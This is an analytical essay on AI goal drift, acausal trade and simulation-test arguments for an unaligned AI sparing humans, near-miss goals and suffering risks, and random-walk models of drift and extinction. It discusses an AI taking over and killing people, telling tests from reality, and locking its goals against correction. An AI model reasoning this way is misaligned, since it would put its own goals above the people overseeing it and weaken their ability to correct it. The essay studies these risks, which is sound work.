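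Soares also thinks an AI would soon recognize that it was in the real world, because reality contains far more computing power than any simulation. For example, the AI could look for the answers to problems that are very hard to solve but easy to check. Matolcsi accepts this for simulations that people could run today, but not for those run by a civilization with the resources of many galaxies, which could even stage the test on a real planet. He also requires the AI to commit itself before it investigates or becomes much more intelligent. An AI that waited until it was sure would fail the test if it was in one, and otherwise it would no longer have this reason to spare anyone.

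A further objection, from Soares, is that the ratio of simulated to real AIs is irrelevant to an AI that cares about paperclips in the real world rather than about its own experiences. Suppose people align their AI in one world out of a billion, and there they run a trillion simulations. Simulated AIs then outnumber real ones by about a thousand to one, so a newly powerful AI might conclude that it is almost certainly simulated. But an AI that cares about real paperclips would treat the test as an offer of trade between worlds. It would compare the paperclips that the successful world would make in exchange with those that AIs in the other worlds would give up, and running more simulations doesn't increase the number offered.

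### Trade without communication

Acausal trade is an exchange between agents that cannot communicate with or affect each other, so each has to predict what the other will do. In the simplest case, two copies of one program are in sealed rooms, and each can press a button that takes $1 from it and gives the other $10. Because the copies have the same information, either both press and gain $9 each, or neither presses and both get nothing.

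Whether a copy should press depends on its decision theory, its rule for choosing between actions. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) describes the two standard rules. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that gives the best distribution over outcomes. Causal decision theory recommends the act that gives the best distribution when everything outside the agent's control is held fixed. An evidential agent presses, because its choice is strong evidence about its copy's choice. A causal agent doesn't, because pressing loses it a dollar whatever the other copy does.

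Yudkowsky and Soares developed a third rule, functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the result of the calculation that both copies run. An agent following this rule also presses. Philosophers dispute whether choosing this way is rational. *On Functional Decision Theory* discusses a puzzle with two transparent boxes, in which a predictor puts a million dollars in one box only if it expects the person to leave behind the other, which contains $1,000. The essay argues that taking both is rational because it always yields $1,000 more than taking one, even though people who take one box nearly always end up richer.

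The two agents do not have to be copies, as long as each can predict the other well enough to base its own actions on the prediction. They could live in distant parts of a very large universe, or in different branches of reality if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right and every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch.

In the bargain that would save people, civilizations that aligned their AI work out what the unaligned AIs in other worlds want and which of them would spare their makers. They then produce some of what an unaligned AI wants, such as paperclips, only if it is the kind that would spare its makers. Both sides can gain because they value resources differently. Many people would give up several distant planets to save one inhabited Earth, while a paperclip maximizer values paperclips equally wherever they are. Christiano thought this kind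 of trade was very relevant to whether AI would kill everyone, but he kept it separate from kindness, since an AI that spares people for a reward is responding to someone's ability to provide that reward.

Suppose that people align their AI in 1% of worlds, and that in the other 99% an AI would give up a billionth of its resources by sparing them. Each successful civilization gives these AIs a millionth of its resources in return. If all worlds are the same size, the AIs give up an average of 0.99 × 10⁻⁹ of a world's resources and receive 0.01 × 10⁻⁶, about ten times as much. A paperclip maximizer would therefore spare people everywhere, and successful civilizations would keep 99.9999% of what they have.

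Unaligned AIs would want many different things, so Soares doubted that the survivors would know which AIs to compensate. Matolcsi answered that each successful civilization can pick a goal at random, in proportion to how often AIs have it, and compensate the AIs with that goal. If there are a thousand equally common goals, AIs with any one goal rule a thousandth of the failed worlds and are compensated by a thousandth of the successful ones, so the ratio of gain to loss stays the same.

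If the AI's loss stays at a billionth, the share of resources that successful civilizations must give up to break even depends on how common those civilizations are.

| Share of worlds with aligned AI | Share of their resources they must pay |
|---|---|
| 50% | one in a billion |
| 1% | one in 10 million |
| one in a million | 0.1% |
| one in a billion | nearly all |

### Soares's case against relying on trade

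Soares objects to the idea that a sophisticated decision theory makes AIs friendly, though he does not deny that they might trade in this way. A paperclip maximizer cooperates only when doing so gets it more paperclips, and people who build one by accident have given it nothing that depends on how it treats them.

Soares illustrates this with a person who holds such an AI in a box. The person guesses that there is a 50% chance the AI will hand over half the universe if released, an average of a quarter of the universe, and lets it out. An AI that intends to break the bargain gets out on the same reasoning and keeps everything. The AI has a reason to keep the bargain only if the person can tell whether it would, and Soares expects that anyone who understood an AI that well could build one with good goals instead.

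This is a strong objection to bargains that people might make before a takeover. It is weaker against trade between worlds, where a mature civilization with its own superintelligence does the predicting. Soares argued that this kind of trade has a different problem, which is that too few worlds would have resources to offer. A 1% chance of success doesn't imply that 1% of worlds succeed, because the chance may reflect our uncertainty about how hard alignment is, and the difficulty is presumably the same in every branch that resembles ours. If alignment is hard, nearly all of those branches fail. Soares calculated that if success required winning 75 coin tosses, so that about one branch in 4 × 10²² succeeded, the survivors could not buy a single star for the branches that failed, even with everything they owned.

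Matolcsi replied that the people who compensate the AI for sparing humans could live in branches that split from ours decades ago. He argued that small physical accidents determine which people are born, and if all those accidents together hardly affected the chance of success, no single person's work on AI safety could affect it much either. Soares agreed that 75 coin tosses would very likely be enough if they began fifty years ago. He remained doubtful about branches that split from ours in the last few years, whose inhabitants would be most likely to regard us as themselves.

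Other species could also pay an AI to spare humans. Greenblatt guessed that evolved species and their successors control about half of all resources, and that many would pay to rescue others like them, or as insurance that they would have been rescued had they failed themselves. Even if their share were one in a thousand, they could cover a loss of a billionth by paying a millionth of what they have. In his own version of the calculation, the AI gives up less than one part in 100 million of its universe and receives one part in a million elsewhere. Soares thought such insurance would be expensive because its members tend to fail together. He added that distant members might find it easier to recreate dead people in a simulation than to pay an AI not to kill them.

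After a private discussion with Matolcsi, Soares later withdrew his claim that distant civilizations could not aim their offers accurately enough at AIs that really exist. He also accepted that an unaligned AI should take the offer if the simulations are convincing. He still thinks the scheme amounts to a sale to aliens, and that people should expect the result to be strange rather than nice. Vladimir Nesov suggested that decision theory might imply that anything people receive will be good for them, but not that they will receive anything.

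It is also uncertain whether successful civilizations would keep their side of the bargain. People who fear an AI takeover now might want to commit themselves, but after a million safe years they may see no reason to give up planets. One critic compared such a promise to a child's vow to spend all future wealth on comic books and action figures, which the adult will ignore. Matolcsi replied that an adult might well keep the vow if it covered only one hundred-millionth of the money. His answer is plausible because the bargain needs only some rich individuals to honor it, but it assumes that individuals will still control their own resources.

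Even a successful bargain wouldn't protect everyone, since an AI still fighting for power might kill billions to improve its chances. The AI also has to decide early, when people are most in its way and it is least able to predict what distant civilizations will do.

### What happens if the AI's reasoning drifts too

These reasons could greatly increase the share of goals that let humans survive. In the earlier model of sparse goals, only one goal in 20,000 gave human survival a positive weight. If there were a 10% chance that an AI with almost any of the indifferent goals would have sufficient reason to spare people anyway, the expected share of goals that left humans alive would be about 10%, which is 2,000 times as large. Nobody has a good estimate of that chance, and the instrumental reasons add little to it because they are temporary or require only scans of people, not living people.

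Some goals would still fall outside the set that would let humans survive. An AI that wants paperclips only on this Earth gains nothing from paperclips elsewhere. Another might want something so cruel that no decent civilization would provide it. Matolcsi would try to negotiate a substitute with such an AI, but accepts that there may be none and that the AI might then destroy the Earth.

For all other goals, human survival would depend on what the AI believes and how it makes decisions, and those can drift as well. An AI that follows causal decision theory would refuse to trade with distant worlds, but it might still spare people in case it is being tested in a simulation, where its behaviour would cause the reward. For this reason, Matolcsi would run actual simulations instead of relying on prediction alone. Because the trade and simulation arguments cover different decision theories, an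 AI could drift from one theory to the other and still have a reason to spare people.

The AI might not settle on a decision rule that supports trade. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that even if acausal decision theories maximize expected utility by their own standard, selection does not necessarily favour agents that use them. An agent that uses causal decision theory may have reason to commit itself to keeping bargains, but DiGiovanni notes in a reply there that this reason applies only where the commitment causally affects other agents' predictions. It would therefore not apply to bargains with civilizations in other branches.

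Changes in belief could be just as dangerous. If the reward for passing a test is 99 times what the AI would give up by sparing people, it spares them only while it thinks the chance of a test is above 1%. If its estimate wandered at random, it might at some point fall below 1%, even briefly, and the AI could then cause an extinction that it could not undo. Matolcsi requires the AI to bind itself early to prevent this, but drift could also erase that commitment. If the chance of this were one in a million each year, the commitment would more likely than not be gone within 700,000 years, long before the billion years he asks for.

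The bargain gives the AI a reason to guard against this drift. Civilizations that reward AIs for sparing humans would want to predict whether an AI will keep doing so, and would offer less, or nothing, to one likely to drift into killing people later. An AI that understood the offer would therefore protect its commitment with the same error correction it uses for its goals. It would have to do this while it still found the offer convincing, because once it had drifted out of that belief, it would have no reason to restore it.

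## Are goals close to human values safer than indifferent ones?

Goals closer to human values don't necessarily lead to a better future. An AI whose goals are nearly right might create a future worse than one in which it kills everyone, so drift toward human values might not help if it stops short of them. The outcome depends on how the goals are wrong as well as how far off they are.

An indifferent goal includes no concern for humans. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips would kill people as a side effect of using their resources, unless it had some other reason to spare them.

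An AI with a hostile goal advances it by harming humans. If it wants there to be no humans, it kills them but has no reason to make them suffer. If it wants humans to suffer, it keeps them alive and probably creates more of them.

A near-miss goal resembles human values but is partly wrong. An AI with such a goal may keep people as they are, change them, or replace them with minds that fit its goal better.

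A goal can be both a near miss and hostile. For example, a goal that is exactly human values with a minus sign in front has almost the same description as human values, but an AI pursuing it would harm people. If the AI keeps people alive to torment them, this goal is in the survivable region. A goal that lets humans survive can therefore be worse for them than one that kills them.

### Why near misses might be worst

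Brian Tomasik argues in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering that many AIs whose goals narrowly miss human values could cause far more suffering than a paperclip maximizer. An AI that has learned to value minds has a reason to create minds that can suffer, while a paperclip maximizer has no reason to create them except as tools. In one of his examples, people ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it unintentionally builds brains that suffer from severe depression, anxiety or schizophrenia.

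A toy model shows how a goal closer to human values could lead to a worse future. Let m, between 0 and 1, measure how well a goal matches human values. Suppose the AI spends a share m of its resources on creating minds, and the average life it creates is worth 2m − 1, where −1 is the worst possible life and 1 is the best. The future is then worth m × (2m − 1).

| Match with human values (m) | Value of an average life | Value of the future |
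|---|---|---|
| 0 | no lives | 0 |
| 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

As the match with human values, m, rises from zero, the future gets worse until m reaches a quarter, and it is no better than an empty universe until m passes one half. This happens because the model assumes that an AI comes to want minds before it understands well what is good for them. If the average life were worth m instead, the future would be worth m², and every step toward human values would improve it.

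Tomasik draws a related curve showing how the risk of a near miss changes with research on aligning AI with human values. If nobody did any, the AI's goals would not be aimed at human values, and the risk would be about zero. If the research succeeded perfectly, the risk would be zero again. The risk peaks somewhere in between, so more research raises or lowers it depending on which side of the peak we are on. The curve covers only near misses, and Tomasik does not claim to know where the peak is.

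People's concern for others sometimes backfires too. Some Buddhists buy captive animals to release them, and hunters have waited nearby to catch the freed birds and sell them again. Nobody would trap birds for this purpose if people didn't care about animals. Tomasik presumes that human concern for animals still prevents more suffering than it causes today, but he doubts that the same must hold for a powerful AI, whose mistakes could far outweigh any good it does.

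Yudkowsky and Soares give further examples of imperfect care on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*. An AI that cares a little about people getting what they want might separate them so that they can't kill each other, then grant each person wishes within an energy budget. With those wishes, all but the most cautious people would ruin their minds or their lives. Or the AI might satisfy people's wishes for spite and revenge as readily as their wishes for love. To save matter, it might copy everyone's brain into a simulated world and leave them alone there. The first people to master that world could then rule the rest until the stars die out.

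Yudkowsky and Soares intend these examples as illustrations, and expect that an AI would not come to care about people even this much. The examples show that an AI can cause great suffering without inflicting it directly. In the simulated world, the cruelty comes from other people, and the AI would prevent it only if it cared how people treat each other.

### A single wrong sign

In the most extreme near miss in Tomasik's essay, an AI has a perfect description of what humanity values, but a cosmic ray flips the sign of its goal. The AI then makes the world as bad as it can by that description. A more accurate description makes the result worse. If campaigners had persuaded the designers to include the welfare of insects, the AI would torment insects as well.

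Error-correcting memory would protect against the cosmic ray, but people make sign errors too. In 2016 an aide to John Podesta, Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman, asked the campaign's IT staff whether an email about his password was genuine. One of them meant to call it illegitimate but typed "legitimate", and hackers got into Podesta's account. Tomasik points out that a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

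OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports a sign error in the training of GPT-2, an early language model with 774 million weights. Researchers were training it to continue stories in a positive tone. Human raters chose the best of four continuations, and a reward model learned from their choices. The training score was the reward from this model minus a penalty for straying from natural language. Then a change to the code accidentally flipped the sign of the reward.

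That would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. Presumably the first error reversed the whole score, which would have rewarded gibberish, and the second made the penalty discourage gibberish again. The model therefore kept writing fluently but optimized for the lowest ratings. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training finished.

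This episode is good evidence that one small error can turn a competent system toward whatever its makers rated worst. It is weaker evidence about catastrophe, because the model could only write text and its makers could still correct it. Its text was also far from the worst people can imagine, since the reward model reflected only what the raters had marked down. Finally, the cause was a programmer's mistake in the training code, not drift in a finished AI.

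Tomasik adds a calculation to show why even rare sign errors might matter. Suppose the future would by default contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. An AI that opposes suffering can remove at most that millionth, but if the sign of its goal flips, it creates nearly all the suffering possible. If the chance of a flip is greater than one in a million, giving the AI a concern about suffering increases expected suffering. Someone who wants more paperclips hardly faces this danger, because most futures contain very few paperclips and an AI that minimized them would destroy almost nothing. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic, and the figure of a millionth is only an illustration.

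### Keeping an AI's goals away from the worst ones

To deal with this danger, Yudkowsky (2017) proposed in *Separation from hyperexistential risk* that an AI's design should be far from any design that would lead to an outcome worse than the AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. Hyperexistential risk is the risk of such an outcome. An AI with an exact description V of human values violates this principle, because a single error could turn V into −V. Anyone who wanted to extort something from the AI could also use the description to find the most effective threat.

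Designers could guard against a flipped sign in the AI's goal by adding a decoy. This is a second part of the goal, W, which says that the worst possible event is someone writing a certain meaningless string of characters on a piece of paper. If the sign flips, the AI covers the universe with these pieces of paper instead of tormenting people. But Yudkowsky expects that an AI working properly would delete the decoy. Nobody would have a reason to write the string if the goal didn't mention it, so the AI could best prevent the event by leaving W out of its successor's goal. A better decoy would be a harmless event that happens now and then anyway, with a weight low enough that the AI spends little effort preventing it.

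Yudkowsky prefers not to give an early AI a complete set of human values. The AI would carry out limited tasks and avoid all side effects except those its operators had approved. If it learned from labelled examples, the people labelling them would give death and everything worse than death the same label. If the AI then sought bad outcomes by mistake, it could not tell torture from death and would have no reason to prefer torture.

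This would not protect people from extinction. Yudkowsky thinks that any AI powerful enough to save the world is unavoidably close to one that would destroy it, but that hyperexistential outcomes are a much smaller target, so designers can stay much further from them. His principle also counts against giving an early AI the goal "what those people want", because whatever identifies the best outcomes by human standards also identifies the worst.

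The principle has become harder to follow since 2017. An AI that learns from human writing learns in detail what people dread, whatever labels its developers use later. Developers could still try to keep this knowledge out of the AI's goals, but the knowledge and the goals would be in the same network, and a later change might connect them.

### Why closeness might still help

Many goals that are close to human values but don't match them would hurt nobody. In two of Yudkowsky's examples, a mind without boredom would make the future dull and a mind that does not value consciousness would leave it empty, but neither would fill it with suffering.

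Suffering also requires minds that can suffer, and few goals call for them. By extremal Goodhart, an AI that maximizes signals of human approval will probably find something that produces stronger signals than a living person does, and will then no longer need people. Failed attempts to give an AI human values may therefore mostly end in human extinction.

An AI would create a universe of deliberate torment only if its designers described human values almost perfectly and a sign error then reversed them. Suppose, for example, that the designers have a 10% chance of describing the values that well and a 10% chance of then leaving the AI vulnerable to a sign error, and that the error has a 1% chance of happening. The chance of all three would be one in 10,000.

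DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, agrees that the worst s-risks (risks of suffering on a cosmic scale) seem much less likely than human extinction. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) argues that s-risks are about as probable as extinction. The two claims may be compatible, because DiGiovanni's covers only the worst s-risks, while the 2017 paper's covers all severe suffering on an astronomical scale.

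An AI with goals close to human values might also care about consent. People in agony usually say they want it to stop, so an AI with a wrong idea of happiness but an otherwise human concern for what people want could learn of its mistake from their complaints. Tomasik allows that the AI that builds disturbed minds might prevent the worst agonies, whereas a paperclip maximizer would simulate people in unbearable pain if the results were useful. A near-miss AI might also misunderstand what makes a mind conscious and so create far fewer minds that can suffer. For these reasons he does not think it obvious that near misses carry more risk of suffering than indifferent AIs.

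Consent is not a reliable safeguard, though. If an AI wants creatures that approve of their lives, it can design creatures that always express approval, whatever they feel. Concern for consent protects existing people better than minds that the AI designs.

Near misses could also be rare overall but typical of the futures in which people survive. If 20% of powerful AIs have the right goals and 5% of the others leave people alive, the AI has the right goals in 83% of the futures with survivors. If only 2% have the right goals and 30% of the others leave people alive, that share falls to about 6%. How a misaligned AI would treat people therefore matters, as well as whether it would spare them.

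### What random drift would do

Because of near-orthogonality, random drift moves good, hostile and near-miss goals alike toward indifference. If the AI started with any of these goals, and the goal was strongly focused on people, drift would therefore make extinction more likely and extreme suffering less likely.

How much less likely this is depends on what "indifference" means. Suppose again that an AI has random weights on 10,000 features, one of which is human suffering. Without diminishing returns, one goal in 10,000 leads the AI to devote all its resources to producing suffering. With diminishing returns, about half of all goals lead it to produce some suffering. Under those goals, if it divides its resources in proportion to the positive weights, it devotes about one part in 5,000 to suffering.

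The expected share of resources that goes to suffering is one in 10,000 in both cases. This is an enormous improvement if the AI started out wanting only suffering, but an increase from zero if it started with no interest in suffering. Even one part in 5,000 can be a great deal, since an AI that controlled 10²⁰ stars would then devote the output of 2 × 10¹⁶ of them to suffering.

If there is a dip around human values, an AI that starts out good has to drift through it to become indifferent. In the toy model, the AI's goal drifts in random steps of one degree, and its match with human values is the expected cosine between the two. A perfect match falls to one half after about 4,550 steps, when the future the AI would create is worth no more than an empty universe. That future is at its worst after about 9,100 steps, and the match is still 0.01 after about 30,000. On the way, the AI could do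 terrible things, or protect its goals from further change while they are at their worst. An AI that starts out indifferent almost never drifts close enough to human values to enter the dip.

All this assumes that goals change in small steps through many dimensions. With only 20 effective dimensions, drift would regularly make indifferent AIs hostile. Goals that change in jumps could be even worse. Suppose an AI stores a perfect description of human values, along with a separate sign that determines whether it promotes or opposes them. If the sign flips at random, the AI spends half its time trying to make the world as good as possible and half trying to make it as bad as possible. It is never indifferent, even though the cosine between its goals and human values averages zero.

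An indifferent AI could also cause suffering without wanting it. DiGiovanni mentions that it might run detailed simulations of evolution or exploit minds for large computations. Drift toward indifference would not eliminate these risks, and might increase them by removing any reluctance the AI had to cause suffering.

### Weighing suffering against extinction

Even if drift replaces some suffering with extinction, people will disagree about whether this is an improvement. Suppose drift raises the chance of extinction from 20% to 90% and lowers the chance of extreme suffering from 1% to 0.01%, and that people otherwise live tolerable lives. If extreme suffering is k times as bad as extinction, the drift is an improvement only if k is greater than about 71.

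The value of k depends heavily on one's moral theory. On some of the views DiGiovanni describes, preventing intense suffering takes absolute priority, so any reduction in its chance justifies the drift. Classical utilitarians also count happiness, and may think losing a vast, happy future is about as bad as getting a vast, miserable one. On a third view, creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is at best neutral. Extinction is then bad mainly for the people who die, and a small chance of astronomical suffering could easily outweigh it.

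Some philosophers would put survival first because of moral uncertainty. Living people can learn more about what matters and correct their mistakes, whereas extinction is final. DiGiovanni replies that futures with extreme suffering also tend to be ones in which human values no longer determine what happens. This reply is especially strong if an AI has decisive power, because no amount of reflection would let the survivors change how it treats them.

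## Is goal drift a random walk, a pull toward a fixed point, or a process that stops?

The calculations so far mostly assume that an AI's goals drift forever, with no pull toward a fixed point. But an AI that regularly compares its goals with a stored copy would return toward that copy whenever it strayed, and an AI that learned to protect its goals perfectly would stop drifting. These possibilities lead to very different futures, even if their early drift looks the same.

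### Three models of drift

Suppose again that d numbers specify a goal. At each step, drift adds to each number an independent random amount with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

In a random walk nothing else happens. The average squared movement on one coordinate after t steps is σ²t, as Majumdar (2009), in *Universal First-passage Properties of Discrete-time Random Walks and Lévy Flights*, notes, because independent steps are as likely to cancel as to reinforce each other. Adding up the d coordinates gives dσ²t, so the typical distance from the start is

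σ√(dt).

It grows without limit, but it takes four times as many steps to go twice as far.

In a mean-reverting process, something pulls the goal back toward a fixed point, more strongly the further it strays. The simplest version, the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, removes a small fraction θ of the distance at each step and then adds the same random amounts as before. The pull reduces the squared distance by a fraction of about 2θ per step, and the noise adds dσ². The two balance when the typical distance is

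√(dσ²/2θ).

The third model is a random walk that may stop. At each step there is a chance h that the goals freeze for good. They drift for 1/h steps on average, so putting 1/h in place of t in the first formula gives a typical final distance of

σ√(d/h).

For example, let d = 100, σ = 0.1 and θ = h = 0.01, so each random step has a total length of about 1. The table gives the typical distance from the starting point, which is also the fixed point of the mean-reverting process.

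| Steps | Random walk | Mean-reverting process | Walk that may freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.6 | 8.0 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 7.1 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 7.1 | 10 |

After ten steps the three models are almost impossible to tell apart, but after 10,000 the random walk is more than ten times as far away as the other two. An experiment can therefore detect a pull only if the experiment runs long enough for the pull to matter. *Drift No More?* (2025) found a pull in conversations with language models, which may have been long enough.

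Walks that may freeze vary widely around the figure of 10. Half of them freeze within 69 steps, at a distance of about 8 or less, but one in ten lasts more than 229 steps and ends at a distance of more than 15.

Suppose human values are at a distance of 10 from the AI's original goals. In the mean-reverting model, each coordinate varies around the fixed point with a standard deviation of about 0.7. A movement of 10 in the right direction is therefore 14 standard deviations, which has a chance of about one in 10⁴⁵ at any given time. With unlimited time the process would eventually get there, because the pull keeps it from drifting off to infinity. A walk that freezes can reach human values only before it freezes. Over any realistic period, both alternatives make a foreign goal even less likely to reach human values than a random walk does, unless the pull leads toward them.

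A pull toward human values must be strong enough to keep the AI's goals close to them. With the same numbers, noise keeps the goals a distance of about 7 from the fixed point. If humans would endorse the future only when the goals are within 5 of that point, the chance of meeting this standard is about 7 in a million. Doubling θ, the strength of the pull, reduces the typical distance to 5.

### Where a pull would lead

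The most likely fixed point for an AI that guards its goals is the goals it already has. The study of lock-in from Forethought describes how an institution run by AI systems could keep returning to its original goals, in addition to using error correction and majority votes. It could store its goal as a complete mind and start a fresh copy whenever a case was unclear. It could often reset its working systems to a tested state, and have systems that had changed little supervise those that had learned a lot. In the example above, a reset every 100 steps would keep the typical distance at 10 or less for as long as the institution lasted. If new ideas still threatened its values, it could forbid the research that produced them. An AI with foreign goals could use the same methods to preserve them.

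Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, proposes making stability one of the AI's own aims. He doubts that designers can simply make part of a system unchangeable, because the parts that can adapt will find ways around it. Instead he would give the AI a metagoal, a goal about its goals. Every N units of time, the AI tries to make the latest change in its goals smaller than the one before. If G(t) stands for its goals at time t and D for the distance between two goals, the metagoal is

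D(G(t + N), G(t)) < c × D(G(t), G(t − N)),

where c is a number below 1. If c is 0.9 and the first change has size 1, the later ones are smaller than 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on, and all of them together come to less than 10.

Goertzel's argument relies on the contraction mapping theorem. If a rule brings any two points closer together by at least a fixed factor, then repeating it leads from every starting point to the same fixed point. For example, repeatedly halving a number and adding 1 takes 10 to 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and so on toward 2, and any other starting number also leads toward 2. Goertzel argues that the metagoal would make an AI's development work like such a rule on average, but he acknowledges that he has only sketched the proofs.

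The sketch has a gap because the metagoal compares successive changes within one AI, while the theorem requires two AIs with different goals to become more alike. Suppose two AIs start 10 apart, and both shift their goals in the same direction by 1, then by a half, then by a quarter, and so on. Each satisfies the metagoal with c = 0.6 and moves a total of 2, but they remain 10 apart. The metagoal makes drift stop fairly near where it began, so it does not lead AIs to a common fixed point, let alone a good one.

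Noise makes the gap more serious. Goertzel expects random disturbances, from the environment and from the AI's own thinking, to prevent the changes from shrinking to nothing. The goals would settle into a small, steady "tremor", like a damped spring that keeps getting knocked. But a spring returns to a resting place, and a rule that limits only the size of each change doesn't give the goals one, so small changes in random directions still add up. Tremors of 0.1 per step would typically carry the goals about 10 away after 10,000 steps and 100 away after a million. To stay near its original goals, the AI would also have to compare its present goals with a permanent record of them.

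Goertzel lists other ways for the method to fail. The AI might spend too little effort on the metagoal, or a rare shock might undo years of stability. The AI might also jump between several stable sets of goals. The metric might not measure the ways in which the goals are changing, which is a real danger because reasonable metrics disagree so much. Goertzel also offers a looser metagoal, moderated goal evolution, in which the AI keeps the pace of change near a target. This limits the speed of drift but not the distance, and he accepts that the AI's goals might become radically different.

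Reflective equilibrium is another candidate for the fixed point. The philosopher John Rawls used the term for the state a person reaches by revising their general principles and particular judgments until they support each other. Goertzel thinks the most promising course is to guide AIs toward equilibria of their own. If they did this in close collaboration with many human communities, he suggests, the process would approximate coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's name for what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. This depends on people taking part, and an AI with decisive power can leave them out. Left to itself, an AI that wants only paperclips has nothing to revise, because its principles and judgments already agree.

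Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, that an AI's self-correction would not lead to human values, because the AI will judge what counts as a flaw by its own standards. Some people become kinder as they reflect, but they start with a conflict between spite and a wish for harmony, and they have motives that favour harmony. More intelligence and discipline would not make a serial killer kind, and drug addiction shows that people can change themselves in ways that make it harder to turn back. An AI's inner conflicts might be between stranger drives, such as one that leads it to encourage users' delusions and one that leads it to make up facts, and it would use other strange drives to resolve them. If it doesn't care about human welfare, it probably doesn't want to start caring either.

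Yudkowsky and Soares add that reflection could remove good motives as well as fail to supply them. An AI with something like human curiosity might replace it with a more efficient way of calculating what information is worth. If developers instilled some partly humane goals, the AI might discard them in an afternoon. They also reject the idea of tricking an AI into believing that it already wants a wonderful future, so that it changes its goals to match, because an AI able to do that reliably would probably notice the trick.

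This is a strong argument against a general law that reflection makes minds kind, but it is less decisive for an AI whose goals came partly from human writing. Yudkowsky and Soares say that AIs lack all the human motivational machinery by default, but if an AI has learned some human motives, it may also have learned human standards for revising them. Its fixed point could then lie somewhere between human values and foreign ones. Nobody has shown where, and such an AI in particular risks discarding the human motives it learned.

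People can supply a pull toward human values themselves by checking what an AI does and correcting it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models alignment as a number τ between 0 and 1. Human verification, at a rate v, closes part of the remaining gap, while a drift pressure p wears alignment away:

rate of change of τ = v × (1 − τ) − p × τ.

Alignment settles at v/(v + p), where v is the strength of verification and p is the drift pressure, so it settles at 90% if verification is nine times as strong as the drift pressure. If verification stops, alignment decays exponentially toward zero. With a drift pressure of 1% a month, it falls from 90% to 45% in less than six years. This decay is an assumption of the model, which gives no evidence for it. But the model shows why a fixed point near human values might not outlast a takeover, because an AI that no one can correct would lose any pull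 that came from correction.

A pull could also come from what an AI needs to function. If an AI builds a long line of successors, each has to be good at gathering resources and making plans, so failures at either tend to get corrected. Concern for humans isn't needed in this way, so its loss doesn't get corrected for the same reason. If each successor has a 1% chance of losing that concern, and nothing restores it, it will more likely than not be gone within 69 generations.

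### When drift might stop

Forethought gives a reason to expect drift to end. A society with some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state will almost certainly be in one given enough time. If the chance were 1% a year, half of all societies would be stable within 69 years, and all but about one in 23,000 within a thousand years.

The argument works only if the yearly chance of entering a stable state doesn't fall too fast. Suppose the chance of entering one is 10% over the first century as a whole and halves each century after that. The chance of ever entering one is then only about 19%. But Finnveden and his co-authors think stability is more likely to grow. An institution could first invest enough to last a few decades, then use that time to find ways of lasting for centuries, without ever choosing a date to fix its values. They also think values might stabilize without much deliberate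 effort once all major technologies have been invented, people no longer age, and AI systems can easily adopt any goal and pursue any goal equally well.

They are especially confident that a civilization could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could simply stop changing. Barring an encounter with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. These judgments are about what an institution could achieve if it aimed for stability, and a single AI that understands its own goals poorly might do much worse.

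A capable AI has a motive to guard its goals, so it would try to freeze them early. If the chance of freezing were 50% per step in the example, the goals would typically end up only 1.4 from where they started. The most plausible course may therefore be a short random walk, while the AI cannot yet understand or protect its goals, followed by a freeze. The freeze would preserve whatever goals the AI has when it learns how to freeze them, whether good or bad.

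### Extinction as an absorbing state

An absorbing state is one that a process never leaves once it enters. Human extinction is an absorbing state, even if the AI's goals keep drifting afterwards. People therefore need the AI's goals to stay survivable at every date, which is much harder than being survivable on any one date.

Suppose a flat boundary divides the space of possible goals in half, and humans survive only if the AI's goals are on one side. The survivable share is roughly half when an AI's goal gives some weight to everything and the AI loses almost nothing by sparing people. Suppose also that the AI's goals start on the boundary. Then only their movement toward or away from the boundary matters, and on any later date they have a 50% chance of being survivable.

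The chance that they have never left the region is much lower. After one step it is 1/2. To stay inside for two steps, the goals must first move inward. The second step then keeps them inside if it goes inward, or if it goes outward but is shorter than the first, which together have a chance of 3/4. The chance of staying inside for both steps is therefore 3/8. For n steps, a theorem that Erik Sparre Andersen published in 1954 gives

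C(2n, n)/4ⁿ ≈ 1/√(πn),

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from 2n. That is 5.6% after 100 steps and 0.56% after 10,000. Of the AIs whose goals are survivable at step 100, only about one in nine has had survivable goals the whole time.

The theorem holds for any independent steps that are equally likely to go either way and can have any size within a continuous range. Majumdar stresses that this is true even if a few of the steps are enormous, and *First-return time in fractional kinetics* (2026) calls this the theorem's universality. Steps on a grid are an exception, because the walk can land exactly on the boundary. If the boundary counts as inside, the chance of staying inside is larger by a factor of √2, according to *Persistence and First-Passage Properties in Non-equilibrium Systems* (2013), which makes it about 8% after 100 steps. Under the theorem, an AI that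 starts at the edge gets no protection from taking smaller steps, and only fewer steps would help.

If survival depends on two independent coordinates and the AI starts at the edge on both, the chance of staying inside the survivable region for 100 steps falls to 0.3%. If goals are directions instead of points in an unlimited space, the chance eventually falls faster, halving about every 4,550 steps when each step is one degree.

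All this assumes that people die as soon as the AI's goals leave the region. An AI might need time to act, in which case a brief excursion might do no permanent harm. But a random walk leaves and returns many times, and each excursion has at least a one in 18 chance of lasting another 100 steps.

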